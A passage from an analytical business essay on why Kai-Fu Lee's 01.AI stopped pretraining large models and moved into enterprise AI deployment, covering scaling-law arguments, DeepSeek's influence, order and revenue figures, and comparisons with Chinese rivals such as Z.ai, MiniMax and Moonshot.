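Here a is a constant, and the exponent is only an example. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The next tenfold increase reduces the error by another 11%, but requires adding ten times as much computing as the first. A developer who finds each improvement far more expensive than the last may therefore be getting results consistent with the law.

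This probably explains why Lee seemed to contradict himself. He told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in the scaling law to doubting it. The same week, he told 36Kr that the decision did not "stem from doubt about scaling laws". In November he had said, more carefully, that the law still held but that ten times the money now bought only incremental gains. He guessed that if GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, GPT-5 might cost $1 billion, GPT-6 $10 billion and GPT-7 $100 billion. His argument is about return on investment, and it can be right even if larger models keep improving.

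They did keep improving. In a 2026 interview on the Chinese web portal NetEase, Lee said that the American lead over China had shrunk to three months when DeepSeek released R1, and had perhaps grown to 12 months with Google's Gemini. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, warned in January 2026 that the gap "may actually be widening", according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. In November 2026, Lee put Chinese open models six to 12 months behind. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he also said American companies had good reasons to spend more, including giving researchers enough computing power for experiments.

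Liang Wenfeng apparently took the opposite view to the one Lee gave LatePost. According to a transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang said that larger models worked better and that DeepSeek had not reached the limit of scaling because it lacked the computing power. Huxiu, which published the transcript, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

Developers also improved their models in other ways, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, uses more computing on each answer by working through a problem step by step. Lee called this a second scaling law and thought it favoured companies like 01.AI, because a model that takes many steps needs to be fast. But the method starts from a pretrained model, so a company that stops pretraining has to get one from somebody else.

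Larger models kept getting much better over the next two years, so Lee was wrong if he meant that they would soon stop. But he may have meant that 01.AI could not earn back the cost of training them. The later progress doesn't refute that claim and arguably supports it, since 01.AI would have had to spend even more to keep up.

### Large models as teachers

Lee still expected large companies to train very large models, mainly as "teacher models" that help train smaller ones. A teacher can label training data for the smaller model or write synthetic data. According to Lee, a model like Yi-Lightning stops improving after a certain amount of real data, but good synthetic text can improve it further.

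His main example was Anthropic, which had released only the two smaller versions of Claude 3.5. Lee said it was keeping the largest, Opus, to train the mid-sized Sonnet, because Opus was too slow and expensive to sell widely and rivals who bought access would use it to train their own models. He offered no evidence for this, and Anthropic put a new Opus on sale in May 2025, so large models can evidently be sold as well as used to train smaller ones.

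The idea helps explain the deal with Alibaba. 01.AI could not afford to train a teacher model, so Alibaba would train one and 01.AI would use it to build small models and applications. Lee asked whether anyone needed to remake Android to write a great mobile application. But 01.AI did not need to hand over a training team to get a teacher. Alibaba was already giving away many of its Qwen models, and an open-weight model can serve as a teacher if its licence permits. The laboratory may have promised something better than the public models, but the transfer also took a large group of expensive engineers off 01.AI's payroll.

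### Would investors have waited?

In March 2024, months before dropping Yi-X-Large, Lee was already predicting a reckoning for unprofitable AI companies (Hetzner, 2024, *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*). In the LatePost interview he compared model startups with SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company of the previous generation. Companies like SenseTime had six to eight years before they had to show accounts fit for a stock exchange, he said, but startups that trained large models had less time because they spent money much faster. In March 2025 he told Bloomberg that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models" (The Edge Malaysia, *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout*).

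Lee had said that a company losing five times its revenue would fail the test, but investors soon backed one that had lost more. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to Fortune (2026), or about six and a half times its revenue. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by April its shares had risen more than 570% from their offer price. MiniMax, which listed there the same month, lost about three times its revenue, and its shares had risen more than 470% by April.

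This was the weakest of Lee's three reasons, though he may still have been right about the mood in January 2025. The Standard credits DeepSeek with spurring the wave of fast-growing startups that reached the stock market a year later, and Lee could not have counted on that. But he also ran a venture capital firm and repeated the claim in March, after DeepSeek had become famous.

### Chips and departures

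Chip shortages also made it harder to continue. In January Lee named chip limits as one of the main handicaps of Chinese startups. In the disputed transcript, Liang Wenfeng put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 H100-class chips, an order of magnitude below the American leaders. He said the shortage also held back its researchers because they could run fewer experiments. Export controls affected all Chinese developers, however, so they help explain why 01.AI could not match OpenAI, but not why it stopped when DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax continued.

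01.AI also lost senior staff in 2024, including Huang Wenhao, its head of pretraining, and the heads of multimodal research and consumer productivity products. Lee told LatePost that some people had left to pursue AGI and that large companies had hired others away with very high salaries. When asked whether ByteDance had poached Huang, he laughed and said he didn't know. He said most of the managers who reported to him had stayed.

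Without the dates of the departures, it is hard to tell whether they contributed to the cancellation of the very large model or resulted from it. Losing the head of pretraining would have made the model harder to build, but cancelling it would also have given ambitious researchers a reason to leave. Either way, 01.AI had a smaller team to protect by December.

### Did DeepSeek cause the retreat?

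The dates do not fit the simplest account, that DeepSeek forced 01.AI to stop training large models. The Next Web, for example, wrote that DeepSeek's open releases "collapsed the economics of model training" and that Lee then conceded the race. But 01.AI dropped Yi-X-Large in the spring of 2024 and told its training staff of the move in mid-December. DeepSeek released V3 later that month and R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1, on 20 January 2025.

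An earlier DeepSeek model may have played a part, though. DeepSeek released V2 with open weights in May 2024 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens. This set off a price war in which Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97%, according to DW (2025). Yi-Large came out the same month at more than ten times V2's price, and within weeks 01.AI had decided that it was too slow and expensive. Yi-Lightning followed in October at 0.99 yuan. Lee did not mention V2 when he explained the decision to LatePost, so the link is only circumstantial. But the price war would have made any expensive model hard to sell in China.

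DeepSeek better explains the last step, from training small models to training none. Lee had told LatePost that "no company should be obsessed with pre-training" once its own pretraining no longer beat open models. He said Yi-Lightning still met this standard because no open model could replace its combination of cost and performance, and that 01.AI would make "pragmatic choices" if one ever did. His claim about Yi-Lightning was doubtful even in January, because V3 was already out and ahead on hard science questions, and R1 made it much harder to defend.

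Customer demand probably mattered at least as much as the rule. According to The Decoder, 01.AI changed course after a surge of requests for DeepSeek from Chinese chief executives in late January. A company that wanted DeepSeek was unlikely to pay for Yi, even if Yi-Lightning suited it just as well.

Lee's opinion of DeepSeek rose as demand for it grew. In early January he said he had "great respect" for it, but that its advantages were similar to 01.AI's and it had yet to show an exceptional lead. In March he spoke of a "DeepSeek moment" for China and called DeepSeek 01.AI's "primary bet". He told Reuters that China had narrowed the American lead to three months in some core technologies, and that it had become "courageous" for a startup to invest in proprietary models, as The Standard reported. Liang and Li report in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu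 Lee* that he called open source "the only viable path forward" at a Beijing forum at the end of the month.

By then Lee was also selling software to companies that wanted to use DeepSeek, and even his criticism of the model suited that business. In TMTPost's *DeepSeek Knows Something about Everything, But Not Everything about Something* (2025), he compared it to a bright graduate with broad knowledge but no deep expertise, and 01.AI was offering to supply that expertise.

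Lee thought DeepSeek threatened OpenAI in the same way. "The biggest nightmare for Sam Altman is that his competitor is free," he said of OpenAI's chief executive. If two models are about equally good and one costs nothing, customers have little reason to pay for the other, so its maker can't recover what it spent on training. Lee put OpenAI's operating costs in 2024 at $7 billion and guessed that DeepSeek's were 2% of that, or about $140 million. He called DeepSeek "infinitely lasting" because its founder could fund it at that level for as long as he liked.

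The argument depends on the free model staying equally good and its maker staying solvent. Lee later estimated that American companies had pulled ahead again. DeepSeek remained in business, but by 2026 it was raising billions of dollars from outside investors. In November 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic, whose best models are proprietary, was preparing to go public. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's claim that the closed approach was unsustainable.

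His argument applied much better to 01.AI than to OpenAI. OpenAI could try to stay ahead of the free models, and it could spread the cost of training over a very large number of users. 01.AI had been selling a model that was nearly as good as the leaders' and much cheaper, and DeepSeek was now giving away a better one.

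## The business since, and the rivals that kept training

01.AI launched its new business on 17 March 2025 with WanZhi, a package for running DeepSeek inside a company. It included hardware (Huawei's Ascend chips were one option), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and software that connected the models to the customer's documents. Zhang reported that it could also run Qwen and 01.AI's Yi models.

DeepSeek's models contain no information about a company's contracts or prices, so WanZhi used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the company's files and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Employees often ask vague questions, so one extra model first rewrites the question as a better search query. Another ranks the passages found, and DeepSeek writes its answer from the best of them. 01.AI said that these two extra models raised recall, the share of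 relevant passages that the search finds, by 60%. Without the starting recall, this figure doesn't show how well the search now works. A 60% increase could mean a rise from 50% to 80%, or from 20% to only 32%.

01.AI aimed WanZhi mainly at small and medium-sized companies, as a standard product it could deliver quickly. By June 2026 Lee wanted much bigger contracts. He told Huxiu that a customer-service or finance tool costing a few hundred thousand yuan might replace ten clerks but would not make a company more competitive, and that he didn't want to lose money on every such job. Instead, 01.AI would go to the head of an organisation and offer to rebuild the organisation's work around AI for roughly ten million yuan.

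### The Palantir comparison

Lee calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China". By 2026 the core of its product was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek, Qwen or Z.ai's GLM, and software that organises a client's scattered data so that executives can query it. The Next Web reported that 01.AI installs both on the client's own machines, because businesses increasingly want to keep sensitive data in-house.

Palantir is an American company that first sold data software to the military and intelligence agencies and later to industry. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* ("Can an old god of the AI age make money just by changing his outfit?", 2026) gives Airbus as an example. In 2015 Airbus wanted to build its A350 airliner faster, but its records of schedules, parts and defects were in separate systems across four countries. Palantir combined them on one platform, and deliveries sped up by 33%.

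Palantir calls the central part of such a system an ontology. It maps the things a business deals with, such as customers, orders and stock, and shows how they are related and what people may do with them. Lee told Huxiu that many companies had installed DeepSeek and then found that nobody used it, because it had no information about who reported to whom or who made which decisions.

The clearest named project is 万蜂智能 (roughly "Ten Thousand Bees Intelligence"), a joint venture with the Thai agricultural conglomerate CP Group to use AI on poultry farms. Lee's example of what AI can do for a livestock company is to reduce chicken deaths. An ontology for such a company might link each flock to its shed, feed and death records, so that a manager could ask which sheds were losing too many birds and what they had in common. Very little of that ontology could be reused for a bank.

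01.AI also sells to governments that want AI under their own control, which Lee calls "sovereign AI". It has projects with the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Neijiang, and it works in Kazakhstan, where Lee sits on the national AI council.

In July 2026 01.AI turned part of this work into standard products, including Boss AI for chief executives and similar tools for salespeople and investors. Lee was already using an assistant called Kaifu AI in his own company. It reads meeting records, picks out key employees and warns him which may be about to leave.

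### Orders and revenue

| Year | Orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| 2025 | About 500 million yuan ($70 million) | 250 million yuan ($35 million), audited |
| 2026 | Over 1.5 billion yuan ($220 million) by May | Results due after the year ends in December |

An order is a signed contract, and it becomes revenue only as 01.AI delivers the work. In 2025, revenue was half of that year's orders. At the same ratio, 2026 revenue would be at least 750 million yuan, three times the 2025 figure, but this estimate is rough because some contracts may run for several years.

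The 2024 revenue figure is uncertain because Zhang described the 100 million yuan as overseas revenue. At the time, 01.AI was selling consumer products abroad and business software in China. If Zhang is right, total revenue was higher, and much of it came from consumer products rather than business software.

The 2026 orders come to more than 6 million yuan, or over $900,000, for each of 01.AI's roughly 240 employees, which is a lot of custom work per person. Some of the contracts may include hardware, as WanZhi did, in which case 01.AI would pass part of the money on to chip suppliers.

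In May 2026, 01.AI aimed to become profitable that year, according to KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO*. By July, Lee was pointing to 2027 instead, according to *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界* (贝, 2026). Lee also said that spending had fallen sharply over the past year and that 01.AI had more demand than it could handle.

In September 01.AI closed its public API. On 28 October it signed an agreement with state-backed investors from Hangzhou and the city's Linping district, who are putting in several hundred million yuan. In return, 01.AI will set up its headquarters in Linping, along with a base for helping local businesses adopt AI. Roughly half of 01.AI's revenue came from outside China, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

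01.AI plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. To prepare, it is dismantling its offshore holding structure and raising another funding round, which Lee expected to close around the time the company publishes its first annual results. Those results should show how much of the 1.5 billion yuan has become revenue.

### How much depends on Lee

In the 虎嗅网 essay, a commentator writing as Er Mao doubts that the business can outgrow its founder and compares 01.AI to a consultancy with one famous partner. Er Mao argues that clients buy because they trust Lee and may leave when he does, and that the rest of the company is slow to learn to sell without him. Er Mao also recalls that after the training staff left, a third of the desks were empty and Lee asked the remaining employees to look at him and smile when they passed him in the corridor.

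Lee's own account supports much of this. He told Huxiu that he had met more than 100 chief executives one to one in the past year and that 10% to 15% of such approaches led to a contract. He expected to see 30 chief executives in two days on a trip to Switzerland. He also said many governments already knew and trusted him because he had advised them before he founded 01.AI.

A hundred meetings at that rate produce 10 to 15 contracts. If those accounted for all of the 2026 orders, each would be worth 100 million to 150 million yuan on average, and losing one client would hurt the company. Otherwise, other people at 01.AI must be selling more than Er Mao suggests.

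Er Mao's other objection is that custom work is hard to repeat. China's earlier generation of AI companies had good algorithms and real customers, but on each project they spent a long time fitting the system to the client, getting it approved and waiting for payment. SenseTime lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.8 billion. In 2025 its customers still owed it more than 3.3 billion yuan on bills over three years old.

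Lee had answered this kind of criticism a month earlier, in the Huxiu interview. He said custom work had never been so easy, because with AI it now took a day, a week or at most a month or two to turn a demonstration into a usable product. He thought tailoring a product to each client might even become necessary for a company to grow large. He also said that although industries differ, their chief executives have much the same problems, so 01.AI can sell its management tools to all of them.

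Lee is probably right about the programming. But SenseTime's trouble came partly from slow approval and payment, which faster programming does little to fix. According to 贝, Lee also told Bloomberg that 01.AI's main constraint was finding people who speak English, Arabic or other languages and can fly out to install its systems. Because its growth depends on hiring such people, 01.AI has not yet made its work easy to repeat.

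Boss AI is a better answer, because 01.AI can sell the same software many times. The evidence so far comes from 01.AI itself, which said its orders had grown about fivefold since it began using its own tools. But over the same period the company also changed what it sold and began signing much larger contracts, so not all of the growth came from the software.

### Three survivors

Three days after the WanZhi launch, Bloomberg reported that Lee had told its television channel he expected only three developers of AI models to survive in China: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. According to TechNode, he thought DeepSeek, whose model he had just started selling, had the most momentum. His list left out all six tigers, including his own company.

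Twenty months later, four of the six were still training general models. Moonshot has done best. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. That month, China Money Network (2026) reported that Moonshot was completing a funding round at a valuation of more than $30 billion. By October its valuation was $50 billion, and it was planning to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026).

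Customers are paying for these models too. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that 61% of what American businesses spent on open models in 2026 went to Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek and 11% to Z.ai's GLM (李, 2026, *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*). The makers of Kimi and GLM, two companies that Lee had left out, together took almost five times as much of this money as DeepSeek.

The market is small, though. Open models supplied 19% of the tokens that businesses used, up from 11%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Businesses were paying less than a fifth as much per token for open models as for proprietary ones, down from about half. One reason is that any cloud company can host an open model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

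Z.ai and MiniMax raised money on the stock market. Z.ai sold its shares at HK$116.20 each in January 2026. They reached a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June, which valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion. By 31 August they had fallen about 60% from the peak to close at HK$1,195, still more than ten times the offer price.

Other events fit the forecast better. After DeepSeek's rise, Baichuan stopped talking about general models and moved into medicine, a move its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had wanted to make since at least 2024. StepFun kept working on general models, but Er Mao considered its results mediocre. Even DeepSeek needed outside investors. It raised $7.4 billion in June 2026, and by October it was seeking another 80 billion to 100 billion yuan ($12 billion to $15 billion) in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

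Lee set no date for his forecast, so it may still come true, but it predicted the next 20 months poorly. Training took enormous sums, as he said it would, but investors funded more companies than he expected.

### What the listed companies earn

The half-year accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax give a good idea of what 01.AI avoided and what it missed. The table's figures for Z.ai come from AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and those for MiniMax come from 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源* (2026). Z.ai reports in yuan, converted here at about 6.7 to the dollar.

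| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth over a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |

The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share awards to staff and changes in the value of financial instruments. Both companies' net losses shrank, but their adjusted losses grew, by 12% at Z.ai and 111% at MiniMax. Each was spending on research at a rate of about $600 million a year, at least twice Lee's January 2025 estimate of what a startup would need for training. The comparison is loose because research budgets also cover salaries, but Lee had not overstated the cost of training.

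Revenue was still accelerating. Z.ai took in about $130 million in August, nearly as much as in the entire first half, and put its annualised revenue at $1.6 billion. MiniMax put its annualised revenue at more than $800 million, with about 80% from business customers, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

Even that would not have made Z.ai profitable at its first-half margins. Its API business kept 24.6% of revenue after the direct costs of providing the service. On $1.6 billion that is about $390 million, less than two-thirds of a year's research spending. For MiniMax, whose overall margin was 17.9%, the same calculation gives about $140 million, or a quarter of a year's research spending.

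Z.ai and MiniMax divide revenue in their accounts by how they sell their models, and neither lists revenue from open-weight models separately. According to Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*, Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue from its API and open platform, a category that also includes coding services. MiniMax earned 63.4% from its platform and business services and the rest from its own apps. These shares do not measure open-weight revenue, because the same API can offer both open and proprietary models, and a company can also charge for installing an open model.

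Z.ai, however, combines open weights with paid access. In June 2026 it released its best model, GLM-5.2, under the permissive MIT licence. 虎嗅网's *智谱开源GLM-5.2* (2026) described the free weights as a way to attract developers who would later pay for the API, a coding subscription or a private installation. 01.AI had tried something similar with Yi, but it kept its best models proprietary.

Z.ai's accounts also point to a risk for 01.AI, whose main business is now installing models on clients' own machines. Such installations brought in 85% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later those sales had fallen by a fifth, to about 130 million yuan, while API revenue had grown more than 27-fold. Installations still had a higher margin than the API. The published margins imply that Z.ai kept about 38% of installation revenue after direct costs, down from about 59% a year earlier.

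Lee accepts that this choice means slower growth. He told Bloomberg that 01.AI was not a "token factory" and that nobody should expect it to grow 50-fold. But he expected it to at least double each year for the next few years, and orders so far are consistent with that.

### Relying on other companies' weights

01.AI now depends on models that other companies choose to give away, and it has no guarantee that they will give away the next ones. It can keep installing a model for clients once it has downloaded it under a licence such as MIT, because the maker cannot take it back. It also avoids the API price rises of 2026, when MiniMax doubled its prices and Moonshot charged more than three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its predecessor.

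Alibaba showed the risk in November 2026, when it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Without the weights, 01.AI can't install Qwen4-Max on its clients' machines, and offering it through Alibaba's API would break 01.AI's promise that their data will stay on those machines. Alibaba, which led 01.AI's main funding round and took over its training staff, can now sell businesses a better model than the Qwen versions 01.AI can use.

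Other makers may follow. TMTPost reported in September that Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were beginning to use their open licences to charge customers. Lee told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competition, rather than a government plan, had led Chinese companies to open their models. "They just want to serve their investors," he said. If so, they will presumably stop opening models when keeping them private earns more. For now, openness can still please investors, as when Z.ai's shares jumped after it opened GLM-5.2 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*).

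Some suppliers are also moving into 01.AI's business. Moonshot has started a programme in which partners send engineers to install Kimi at clients' offices. Z.ai's revenue from AI agents for businesses rose by 304% in the first half of 2026. Both can adapt a new model for clients before releasing it, while 01.AI has to wait until they publish the weights.

Chinese government policy is a further risk to the half of 01.AI's business that is abroad. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported that in July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. A foreign government that wants AI under its own control might hesitate to build on these models if it may be unable to get their successors.

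01.AI's main protection is that it can switch models. Lee says it will install models from any country, as long as they are legal where the client is. Much of its work goes into organising the client's data, which a new model can use just as well as the old one. 01.AI could therefore manage without one supplier as long as another kept releasing good models. If they all stopped, its clients' systems would work as well as before but fall further behind each year.
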